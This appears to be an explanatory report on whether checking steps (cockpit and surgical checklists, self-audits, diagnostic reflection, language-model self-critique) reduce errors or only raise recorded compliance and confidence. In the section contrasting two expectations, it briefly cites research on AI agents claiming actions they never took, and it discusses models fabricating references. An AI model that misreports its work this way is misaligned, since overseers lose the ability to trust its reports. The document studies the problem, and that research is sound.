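# Whether checklists, self-audits and self-critique improve accuracy or only its appearance

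## What a checking step is and how to tell whether it works

A checking step is any step that people add to a piece of work to catch errors before someone accepts it. Pilots read through a list before take-off, employers inspect their own workshops, journals ask authors to confirm their references, and users of a language model (a text-generating program such as ChatGPT) tell it to go over its own answer. Degani and Wiener (1990) mention in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a report for NASA, that people objected to them several times that the subject looked too plain to need studying.

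Suppose an editor asks an author, "Did you check this citation?" The author might say yes after opening the cited article, seeing that it does not support the sentence, and fixing the problem. The author might also say yes after opening the article and finding nothing wrong, or without looking, because they remember it well enough and have a deadline. The editor cannot tell from the answer which of these happened.

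*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers in computing, and 57.1% of those who answered the question said they check "every single time" that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of medical writing and found some error in 16.9% of claims with a reference attached, and a serious error in 8.0%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different fields. But when an author says they checked, an editor can't tell from that answer whether the author's citations are accurate.

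The same survey contains weak evidence that respondents over-report their checking. Of those who use AI tools, 86.7% said they always verify references the tools supply, while 41.5% of all respondents admitted to having pasted a ready-made reference entry without checking it. Xu and colleagues take these figures as a sign that people exaggerate their diligence. They may be right, but a person could honestly give both answers, because the first question covers only references from AI, the second covers any entry ever taken from the internet, and most of the 41.5% said they do this rarely.

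Checking references matters more now that language models supply references to works that do not exist. According to a count from *The Lancet*, cited in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. Xu and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that conferences and journals ask authors to attest that they have verified their citations. More editors would then ask authors whether they had checked, and authors would say they had.

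### The basic terms

A checklist sets out the actions a task requires so that nobody forgets one, which is roughly the definition in *Checklists* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* distinguishes two ways of using a checklist, Read-Do and Do-Confirm. A cook who follows a recipe line by line is using Read-Do. A traveller who packs from memory and then goes through a packing list at the door is using Do-Confirm. Only the traveller is checking finished work, because the cook uses the recipe to prevent omissions rather than to catch them.

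An audit compares evidence with stated criteria and documents the result, as when an outside accountant goes through a sports club's books. *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the international standard definition, which also requires that auditors not be responsible for what they audit. An organisation can therefore audit itself if the people doing the audit are not responsible for the work under review.

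That separation may disappear in a self-audit, such as when a restaurant owner walks through the kitchen with the inspector's form a week before the inspection. *Final Policy Concerning the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Treatment of Voluntary* (2000), from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, requires a self-audit to be a "systematic, documented, and objective" review by or for the employer. "Objective" is a weak requirement here because, after comments from small firms and others, OSHA dropped the draft's reference to safety professionals and allowed anyone competent to spot the hazards, including managers, to do the audit. OSHA did require findings to be documented when they are made, and it excluded casual observations, so a self-audit under this policy always leaves a written record.

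Self-critique means finding fault with one's own draft, usually to revise it, as when a student rereads an essay the way a hostile marker would. An attestation is a statement that a check took place, made by whoever did the work. Most people make one whenever they tick "I have read the terms and conditions". The formal definition, which NIST's *attestation* entry takes from an international standard, is stricter and requires the statement to rest on a decision that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013) notes that the statement "conveys the assurance" that they are, but a tick conveys the same assurance even if no review came before it.

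A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of all the text so far. According to Xu and colleagues, this is how real author names and plausible titles get combined into references to works that don't exist. When a user adds an instruction such as "find any errors above and correct them", the model generates its review in the same way, with its first answer now part of the text it continues from. Unless the model can search or run a program, it has no new evidence. Researchers call this kind of review, done without new evidence, intrinsic self-correction.

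Self-critique sometimes appears to help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer 40 mathematical problems, criticise their answers and revise them once. Models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained 2–5% in accuracy. On 40 problems that is one or two more correct answers, so the study is more useful as an example of the procedure than as evidence that it helps.

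### The parts of a checking step

A checking step has five parts: a reminder, a search for errors, a revision, a report, and whatever someone then does with the report. The parts usually share one name, so it is easy to credit all of them with what one of them did. The cockpit is a good place to see one part happen without the others, because Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews over 72 flights without telling them the specific purpose of the observations.

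The reminder brings the item to mind at the right moment. In the cockpit, one pilot reads an item aloud and the other responds. Some crews did not read the card. At night, a pilot would take it out but leave the light off and recite the items from memory. Others touched the card in its slot without taking it out, which Degani and Wiener interpreted as a habit that linked a hand movement to the procedure.

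The search is the act of looking. Under heavy workload, such as on the approach to landing, pilots often gave the correct response as soon as they heard the item, without verifying the setting. A person can also look in good faith and still miss the fault. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2009), in *Hidden Complexities of Cockpit Operations*, quote a pilot who took off with the flaps (wing surfaces that add lift at low speed) at position 1 when the crew had meant to use 5. There had been no rush, and the pilot remembered looking at the gauge, touching the handle and saying "flaps 5". Degani and Wiener attribute this kind of error to repetition, which builds a mental model of the task that makes the work faster but can override what people see. Many of the 15 pilots they interviewed had at some time seen a wrong setting as the right one.

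So the opening case needs a fourth author, who opens the article and reads it but still sees the claim they remember, even though it isn't there. Language models may make a similar mistake. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (2026) suggests that a model's audit of its own answer can detect uncertainty in fragile reasoning and still miss a fluent false statement.

The usual remedy is a different checker. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which covers safety checklists in fields such as radiotherapy, advises that forms for intercepting errors work best when the person who did the task is not involved. A fully independent check also requires that the checker has not seen the first result and does not share its source of error. Having a second person present does not guarantee a second check. In some cockpits, the pilot reading the checklist never looked up from it, so the crew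 lost the second visual check that the procedure provides for.

Revision can go wrong in both directions. Call the share of wrong items before the review *E*. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of those wrong items that the review turns right, and the harm rate, *h*, is the share of right items that it turns wrong. The share of errors afterwards is

*E*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *E*)*h*,

and the review pays only if *rE* is larger than *h*(1 − *E*). With Baethge and Jergas's 16.9% as the starting point, an author who repairs half the bad citations can afford to spoil about one good citation in ten before the exercise does net damage. If only 5% were bad to begin with, the allowance shrinks to about one in forty. Good work is easier to make worse, simply because there is more of it to spoil.

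The report is the spoken "flaps 5", the tick or the "yes". It can come before the search, as when several pilots called out every response and only then looked at the controls. The report can also help prevent omissions. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that an operator omits about one item in a hundred when the list has no place for a tick, and about three in a thousand when it has one. A tick shows an interrupted person where to resume, but only if they tick each item as they complete it. In the same research, some operators performed several steps and then ticked them all off at once.

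Someone then acts on the report of a check, or relaxes because of it. The purposes Degani and Wiener list for a cockpit checklist include aiding recall and giving managers and regulators a means of quality control over pilots. In publishing, readers may have little to rely on beyond the author's "yes". Of the 30 reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 76.7% did not check references carefully, and 91.5% of all respondents held authors primarily responsible for the references. A report can therefore lead to more missed errors, even when the check itself changes nothing, if a reader relies on it and skips a look that would have caught something.

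### Errors, records and confidence

Researchers can measure three things about a checking step: whether errors fall, whether more checks appear in the records, and whether readers become more confident. All three are often called "effectiveness", and a study may measure only the easiest one.

Counting errors requires a method that is more accurate than the work being checked. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) put the rate of fabricated references in surveys of language-model research at 17%. Reading the reference lists of 50 surveys from their source files gave a rate of about 0.14%, and nearly all of the earlier figure resulted from how citations had been extracted and classified. If a journal had tested a citation check with the first method, most of the "errors" counted would have been ones that no author could remove. Baethge and Jergas's figures are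 better supported, because raters agreed well in the seven studies that reported agreement (an average kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Recorded compliance is the share of required checks that the paperwork or log shows as done, and observed compliance is the share that an outside observer or a recording shows as done. PSNet mentions studies in which staff completed electronic checklists more often than paper ones, but patients may not be better off as a result. Measuring observed compliance takes far more work. For *Designing a Better Error Trap* (2010), Berman and Dismukes sat in on 60 flights at three airlines and concluded that checklists and monitoring are less effective than people generally assume.

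Confidence is the easiest of the three to change. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot questions, and gave its answers zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got citations drawn at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, although people trusted the random ones less than the relevant ones. Participants checked a citation for only 9.77% of the answers that had any. Trust was lower where they did check, but this is a correlation, and people with doubts probably check more. Merely offering a way to check may be enough to raise trust. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), one participant said that having verification functions at all showed a concern for reliable data.

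Higher confidence is fine if the work deserves it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, exactly half of which were wrong. Participants judged 57.3% of the answers correct when they saw only the answer, 64.5% when they also saw the model's reasoning, and 66.0% when the answer came with an explanation arguing for it.

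Palod and colleagues conclude that such material wins acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but their own breakdown fits that conclusion poorly. Acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0% with the reasoning and 74.0% with the explanation. Acceptance of wrong answers hardly moved, from 54.2% to 54.0% and 58.0%, on roughly a hundred judgments per group. At least in this small sample, most of the added acceptance was for right answers. The overall rise could not have shown this, because seeing it requires knowing which answers were right.

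Compliance records also can't show whether a check improves accuracy. Suppose two journals each publish 1,000 citations, 170 of them wrong, and both start asking authors whether they have checked their citations. Every author says yes, so recorded compliance is 100% at both. At one journal the authors do check, and they correct half the errors without introducing new ones, which leaves 85, while at the other nobody checks and 170 remain. Readers who see a "references verified" notice have the same reason to feel reassured by either journal. Telling the two apart requires someone to check the citations against the cited articles, however much data there is on compliance or reader trust.

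Compliance records are still useful alongside an error count. If errors stay the same, observed compliance helps show whether the check didn't work or nobody carried it out, and these problems need different fixes.

### Two expectations

Supporters of checking argue that skill does not protect people from every kind of error. PSNet separates slips, which are lapses in tasks people do automatically, from mistakes, which come from faulty planning or judgment and often from inexperience. Practice prevents many mistakes but does much less to prevent slips, because practice is what makes a task automatic. *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* describes the standard example, a 1935 crash that killed two expert pilots who had taken off without releasing a lock on the aircraft's controls. Boeing responded with checklists. If the argument is right, a check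 should help experts as well as novices, and it should help most with omissions. Supporters can cite early studies of surgical checklists that found fewer deaths and complications, but PSNet does not expect checklists to help much with diagnostic errors.

The opposing expectation is that a check becomes a display for whoever receives the report. A manager or an editor nearly always sees the ticked box but rarely sees the search behind it. Ticking takes a second while searching takes minutes, so when time is short or the tick brings a reward, people may search less and simply tick the box, even if they don't intend to cheat. Critics have made the same charge against audits, which some regard as rituals, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites cases of AI agents claiming actions they never took.

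The pilot who touched the handle and said "flaps 5" doesn't quite fit either view. The check failed to catch a slip it should have caught, and the pilot was probably not performing for management, since the pilot's own safety was at stake. Still, the two views predict different things. If checks mainly catch slips, errors should fall where people actually look, with the largest drop in forgotten steps. If checks are mainly display, recorded compliance should rise while errors stay the same, and the gap between recorded and observed compliance should widen as more comes to depend on the record.

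## Checklists as reminders in surgery and hospital care

Surgery is a fair test of whether checklists catch slips. Teams repeat the same preparations many times a week, and because several people share the work, a step can be missed when each assumes someone else has done it. Researchers can also count deaths and complications.

The best-known list is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) developed in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes its 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in the operation. At sign-in, before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, the procedure, the consent, and that a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. They also go over allergies, breathing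 problems and likely blood loss. At time-out, just before the first cut, the whole team confirms that everyone has given their name and role, and checks the patient and procedure again. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns, and the team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the last hour or doesn't need them. At sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse reviews the needle, sponge and instrument counts and the label on any specimen, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

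The antibiotic item shows how a checklist can prevent an omission. Antibiotics given shortly before the incision reduce wound infections, but some hospitals gave them on the ward, where delays were frequent. The time-out comes before every incision, so nobody has to decide whether to check, and the team can still give a missed dose. The item also names the drug and the time limit, because anyone who had forgotten the antibiotics would say yes to a general question such as "Is everything ready?" Because the team answers aloud, an anaesthetist who knows the patient hasn't had the dose can correct a surgeon who assumes otherwise.

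A checklist pause works less well when nothing in the operation prompts it. Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, cite a New Zealand hospital where teams used the list at the start of 99% of operations but at the end of only 2%. They suggest that people are unsure when to do the sign-out, the check at the end, because no specific event triggers it.

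### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

Haynes and colleagues studied eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania, following 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 after. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% (about 56 patients) to 0.8% (about 32). Major complications, such as pneumonia or an infected wound, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

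One hospital fits the reminder account very well. At site 5, in a low- or middle-income country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. It had only 9% of the patients but accounts for about half of the overall fall in wound infections and over a third of the fall in complications. The result stayed statistically significant whichever hospital the researchers left out, so it does not depend on site 5 alone, but without site 5 complications would have fallen by about 2.9 percentage points instead of 4.

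The improvement at Site 1 is harder to explain by reminders. Teams there performed all six safety steps that the researchers tracked for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% after it, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication might be responsible, since the checklist also required introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure. The drop might also have been due to chance or to something else that changed at the hospital that year.

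A before-and-after study removes the fixed differences between hospitals by comparing each hospital with itself, but it can't separate the checklist's effect from those of other changes between the two periods. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, the checklist came with a local leader, training, and information about where each hospital was falling short, and three hospitals moved their antibiotics into the operating room. Staff may also work more carefully when they know they are in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the room made no difference to the result, which slightly reduces this concern, but teams without an observer could still have known about the study.

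Surgery also tends to get safer over time. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later study of Auckland City Hospital, one of the original eight, which found that outcomes there improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist was introduced. A before-and-after comparison would have included some of that improvement. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year for this reason, and a slow trend is unlikely to nearly halve deaths in so short a time.

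A much larger test then came from Ontario, where the health ministry made hospitals report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months of surgery before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals. They left out the three months immediately before and after each hospital adopted its checklist. Deaths went from 0.71% of 109,341 procedures to 0.65% of 106,370, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%.

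The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). An odds ratio compares the odds of dying after the change with the odds before it. For rare events it is close to the ratio of the two risks, so 0.91 means about 9% fewer deaths. The interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, rules out anything like the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009, and Urbach and colleagues are right that a lack of statistical power can't explain that difference. But it doesn't rule out a reduction of 10% or even 20%, so the lack of a significant reduction doesn't show that the checklist saved no lives. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, it came to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

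The results for individual hospitals add little. None of the 101 had a significant change in deaths, but a typical hospital performed about 650 operations in three months, and four or five expected deaths are too few to detect anything but a large change. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three, but at the usual 5% threshold, about five of the 101 would show a significant change by chance.

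The Ontario study shares the basic design of the 2009 study, so background trends are a problem for it too. Because surgical outcomes usually improve over time, these trends would more likely have made the checklist look better than it was. How complications were measured is a more serious concern. Haynes and colleagues used trained data collectors who followed patients through their hospital stay, while the Ontario figures come from administrative records. Those records miss some complications, which could hide a change, but they are much less likely to miss deaths.

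### Studies with better comparisons

*Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland* (2019) used data on all admissions to the country's acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014, including 6.8 million operations. Scotland introduced the WHO checklist between 2008 and 2010. To account for any trend already under way, the study used an interrupted time series, which tests whether results after a change depart from the trend before it. The Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths* reports a 36.6% reduction in deaths since the checklist was introduced.

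In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate in the *BMJ*, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, two of the surgeons behind the 2009 study, point out that deaths did not fall in the same way among patients who had no operation. This makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out other improvements in surgery, and the checklist was only one part of a national safety programme. Haynes and Gawande also say the death rate fell by 39% "during" that programme. This appears to be the fall over the whole 14 years, from 0.76 to 0.46 deaths per 100 procedures in The Herald's report, and eight of those years came before the checklist.

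Randomisation deals with more of these problems. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a Norwegian stepped-wedge trial, a design in which every group eventually gets the intervention but chance decides the order. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals started using the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart. During the rollout, some specialties had the checklist while others were still waiting, so the researchers could, at least in principle, separate its effect from other changes over time.

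Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% when teams used all three parts of the checklist. That figure excludes 820 procedures in which teams used only some of it or none. Across all procedures that were supposed to include the checklist, the rate was 12.4%, which implies a rate of about 15% for the excluded ones. The second comparison is fairer because it doesn't depend on who completed the checklist, and the fall is still large. Deaths went from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.151).

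However, the trial randomised only five specialties, and the patients treated with the list were quite different from those treated without it. Orthopaedic operations made up 32.7% of the procedures without the list and 55.3% of those with it, and orthopaedic patients had fewer complications than heart and chest patients to begin with. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, illness, urgency and time, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the list, but this analysis left out the 820 procedures. The trial is good evidence that complications fell, but weaker evidence that they fell by 40%.

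*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) also describes a trial that randomised 700 individual patients at an Indian hospital. The death rate was 10% without the checklist and 5.7% with it, but the total complication rate did not fall significantly. Staff knew which patients were getting the checklist, and habits they learned from it could carry over to the other patients, which would make the checklist's effect look smaller than it was.

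De Jager and colleagues reviewed 25 studies. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that reported them, and deaths in 4 of 18. None of the 13 studies of deaths in developed countries found a significant fall, while 3 of the 4 in developing countries did. This is roughly what the reminder account predicts, because a checklist can only prevent omissions that people are making, and hospitals in richer countries may already have been doing most of the steps. But a fall in deaths is also easier to detect in hospitals where more patients die.

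The more recent review by Qaiser and colleagues appears much more favourable, with lower mortality in 12 of 13 studies, but it counts only the direction of each result. Its table shows that deaths rose at one Swiss hospital, which must be the exception, so the 12 must include Ontario's non-significant fall. Most of the studies also had no concurrent control group. The count is some evidence that the checklist doesn't do harm, but it can't show how much the checklist helps, so the older review is the better guide.

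### Completed lists and healthier patients

Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 25,513 adults at a Dutch university hospital and compared deaths by how fully surgical teams had completed the checklist. Relative to the period before the checklist, the odds ratio for death was 0.44 for patients with a completed list, 1.09 for those with a partly completed one and 1.16 for those with none. They concluded that the benefit depended "crucially" on compliance, though this kind of comparison may not settle whether the checklist itself reduced deaths.

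Teams don't complete lists at random, though. In a reply to their critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues cite the Dutch data as evidence that teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die whether or not the list is completed. A crisis during the operation could also stop a team from finishing the list. In that case, the incomplete list would be a result of the patient's condition and not a cause of the death.

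Van Klei and colleagues adjusted for patients' characteristics, other illnesses and surgical specialty. The Ontario paper quotes different odds ratios for death from the same Dutch study, apparently from before the adjustment: 0.23 for completed checklists, 1.16 for partial ones and 1.57 for none. The 1.57 can hardly be an effect of the checklist, because patients who didn't get one were in the same position as everybody before it existed. They must mostly have been sicker. Adjustment lowered the 1.57 to 1.16 and cut the apparent benefit of a completed checklist from 77% lower odds of death to 56%. Hospital records don't capture everything that makes an operation risky or rushed, so a fuller adjustment would probably shrink the benefit further.

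The more reliable figure from this study includes every patient treated after the checklist was introduced, whether or not anyone completed it. Deaths fell from 3.13% to 2.85%, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.98). The reduction is useful if it's real, and the odds ratio falls within the Ontario study's confidence interval.

Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, studied five English hospitals after the list became compulsory there and found complication rates of 11.2% with a completed list and 16.9% without. These figures have the same problem as the Dutch ones, because a completed list may be a sign of a calm operation on a fairly healthy patient.

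### Catheter infections and childbirth

The best-known hospital checklist outside surgery is for central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins and that can let bacteria into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reported on 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan. The units promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible and removing unneeded lines. Within 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central line use.

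The checklist was only part of the intervention. Units also kept the supplies together on one cart, staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and teams received regular reports of their infection rates. The study had no control group, so it couldn't show which of these measures mattered, or how much infections would have fallen without them.

In *'Matching Michigan'*, Bion and colleagues (2013) tried to repeat the result in England by introducing a similar programme to groups of intensive care units in stages. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days. However, the decline did not speed up after units had their training, and infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care fell in parallel. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement in infection control, though a simple before-and-after comparison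 would have attributed all of it to the programme.

Marsteller and colleagues (2012) got a better result when they randomly assigned 45 American intensive care units to start the programme early or late (*A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections in intensive care units*). Infections fell to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter days in the early group, compared with 2.16 in the group still waiting. The programme probably can reduce infections, but England's experience suggests that it adds less where hospitals are already improving for other reasons.

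*Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau et al., 2017) reports the results of BetterBirth, a trial that randomised 120 health facilities in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, half of them to eight months of coaching in the use of a childbirth checklist. Observers watched births at some of the facilities. After two months, attendants with coaching performed 72.8% of 18 essential practices, such as washing their hands, against 41.7% in the comparison group. At 12 months, after the coaching had ended, the figures were 61.7% and 43.9%.

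The trial followed more than 157,000 mothers and their babies. The mother or baby died, or the mother had a severe complication, in 15.1% of cases with the programme and 15.3% without it (relative risk 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18). Poor compliance can't fully explain the lack of a clear difference, because observers saw practice improve a great deal. Perhaps attendants still left out too many steps, or the steps that improved weren't the ones that prevent most deaths. A reminder also doesn't help when a drug is missing or an attendant doesn't know how to revive a baby who isn't breathing.

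### The dispute over Ontario

Many critics of the Ontario study thought hospitals had used the checklist badly. In an editorial that PSNet summarises, Lucian Leape argued that a checklist works only if hospitals adapt it to local conditions, train people and involve the whole team, and that governments should support this work rather than mandate the checklist. Others argued that hospitals had exaggerated their compliance, that staff had complied grudgingly, or that the study had allowed too little time for results to appear.

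The complaint about compliance has some merit. Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that, but these were their own figures. At a Vienna hospital, Bekos and colleagues found the form in 93% of patients' charts, but only 22% of the forms were complete.

Haynes and Gawande's objection that the analysis came "only three months since introduction" is weaker, because the Ontario window opened three months after each hospital adopted the checklist and ran for another three. In Haynes and Gawande's own 2009 study, data collection resumed during the first week of use. If three months is too soon for a checklist to work, something else must explain the 2009 results. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter windows and got similar results. The province did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals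 used some special intervention or educational programme.

Urbach and colleagues accepted that better training or monitoring might produce a larger effect, but their claim was about the list as Ontario had introduced it, under a mandate much like those elsewhere. They also noted that few critics had considered whether the list itself does less than the early studies suggested. That complaint seems fair, because no result could count against the list if we blame every failure on poor use and credit every success to the list.

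Hospitals in South Carolina could volunteer for a programme of coaching and team training built around the surgical checklist. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed the programme but not at the others, and there was no effect across the state as a whole. Haynes and Gawande see this as evidence that the checklist works when hospitals have proper support. In the same debate, David Urbach and Justin Dimick attribute the difference to selection, because hospitals that finish a demanding programme differ from those that don't. Haynes and Gawande largely concede this when they say that teams with the capacity to improve are the most likely to use the checklist well, so it remains unclear how much the checklist itself contributed.

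One small American study that de Jager and colleagues review tried to separate the effect of training from that of the checklist. The complication rate was 23.6% among earlier patients, 15.9% when the team had only had training and 8.2% when it also used the checklist. But the last group had just 73 patients, six of whom had complications, and patients were not randomly assigned to the groups.

A better test would randomise hospitals to a mandate alone or a mandate with coaching, and compare all their patients, whether or not teams completed the list. Independent observers would record which steps teams performed, starting before the coaching began. If poor use explains the Ontario result, the coached hospitals should perform more of the steps, and fewer of their patients should die or have complications. If the list itself is weak, the coached hospitals should perform more of the steps but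 have the same outcomes, as in BetterBirth. If teams were already performing nearly every step before the coaching, a reminder could prevent few omissions.

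## Whether people find their own errors on a second look

A surgical team that forgets to give antibiotics already knows the patient needs them, so a timely reminder is enough. But a doctor who mistakes a blood clot in the lung for pneumonia hasn't forgotten anything, so a second look can help only if the doctor starts to doubt a diagnosis that seemed convincing a few minutes earlier, often without any new facts.

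People can overlook a forgotten step even when they use a checklist. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 caused mainly by crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and then failed to catch the omission with the checklist. These figures can't show how often checklists succeed, because they leave out flights on which the crew caught the omission and avoided an accident.

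### Diagnostic checklists

Researchers can test whether a second look improves a diagnosis by giving doctors cases with an established answer. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 29 controlled experiments on tools meant to improve clinical reasoning, with 2,732 medical students and professionals. After they excluded three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand, the tools improved accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

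Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At a g of 0.20, the average person with a tool would score higher than about 58% of people without one, compared with 50% if the tool had no benefit. Staal and colleagues call this effect small but clinically important. They found no factor that predicted a larger improvement, but with so few studies to compare, they could easily have missed one.

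AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, separates content-specific checklists from process-focused ones. A content-specific list supplies medical knowledge, such as the possible causes of chest pain, while a process-focused list is meant to make doctors think more deliberately, with questions such as "what else can it be?"

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested SLOW, a process-focused tool that prompts doctors to consider whether they are sure, what is missing from the data, and whether the opposite might be true. Medical professionals were randomly assigned to solve cases designed to mislead them, either with or without the tool. The tool didn't improve their accuracy, although participants believed it was effective.

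Content-specific lists have done somewhat better. AHRQ cites several studies in which a checklist reduced errors in reading ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Accuracy was 50.1% with another content-specific list and 41.9% without it. AHRQ also lists an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues that compared the two kinds directly, in which only the list of possible diagnoses had a significant effect. But the benefits are often small or limited to some clinicians. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (2026), 31 paediatricians each read ten children's ECGs, and the 17 who had a checklist did not do significantly better. A trial that small could have missed a moderate benefit.

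In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues gave 90 advanced medical students six computer-based cases. Some students had to write down every diagnosis they considered, and others did this and also got a list of 17 possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint. The list improved accuracy only when it included the correct diagnosis, so whoever writes such a list has to anticipate the answer. The students seem to have benefited more from the information on the list than from the instruction to consider alternatives.

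A list of criteria can also replace one kind of error with another. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* compared therapists who used a checklist to diagnose written cases with therapists who relied on open judgement. For a patient with generalised anxiety disorder, the odds of a false diagnosis rather than the correct one were about five times as high with open judgement. For a patient with depression, though, the odds of giving no diagnosis were about twenty times as high with the checklist. The strict criteria probably prevented some false diagnoses but also caused therapists to miss some real disorders.

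### Structured reflection

In guided reflection, doctors return to their first diagnosis, review the grounds for it and consider alternatives, which takes more work than answering a question like "are you sure?" A finding that doesn't fit the diagnosis can work like new information if the doctor passed over it the first time, even though it was already in the notes.

*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a review of 44 studies, reports an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). That is nearly twice Staal and colleagues' figure for reasoning tools in general, but their figure excludes tools meant for teaching, so the difference doesn't show that reflection works better than checklists.

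In the trial *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, medical students diagnosed skin conditions, then either reflected on each case using a set procedure or did an unrelated activity before giving a final diagnosis. Accuracy was 49.7% with reflection and 38.4% without. Since both groups had a pause and a chance to change their minds, the reflection itself probably made the difference. Unlike the doctors who used SLOW, the students who reflected were more accurate than the others but not significantly more confident.

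Reflection seems to help mainly with difficult cases, according to *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, a review of the method. This makes sense because most first diagnoses in easy cases are right, so reconsidering them can fix few errors but could introduce many. *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, a very small study, shows this risk. Its 14 participants diagnosed X-rays before and after going through a checklist designed for work with AI. None became more accurate and three became less accurate, which lowered the average from 73% to 67%. Six of the 14 were more confident afterwards.

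### Exam answers that students change

Students who revise exam answers usually gain from it. The Manitoban's *Multiple choice exams* (2010) describes a study by the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues, in which judges looked for eraser marks on more than 1,500 exams. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by two to one. Education Week (2013) reports on 8,000 people who took a test run by ETS, a large testing organisation. Changing answers raised the scores of 71.7% of test takers in the quantitative section and 77.1% in the verbal section. Everyday Psych's *Going Against Your Gut* cites a review of 33 studies, none of which found that students lost marks on average by changing answers.

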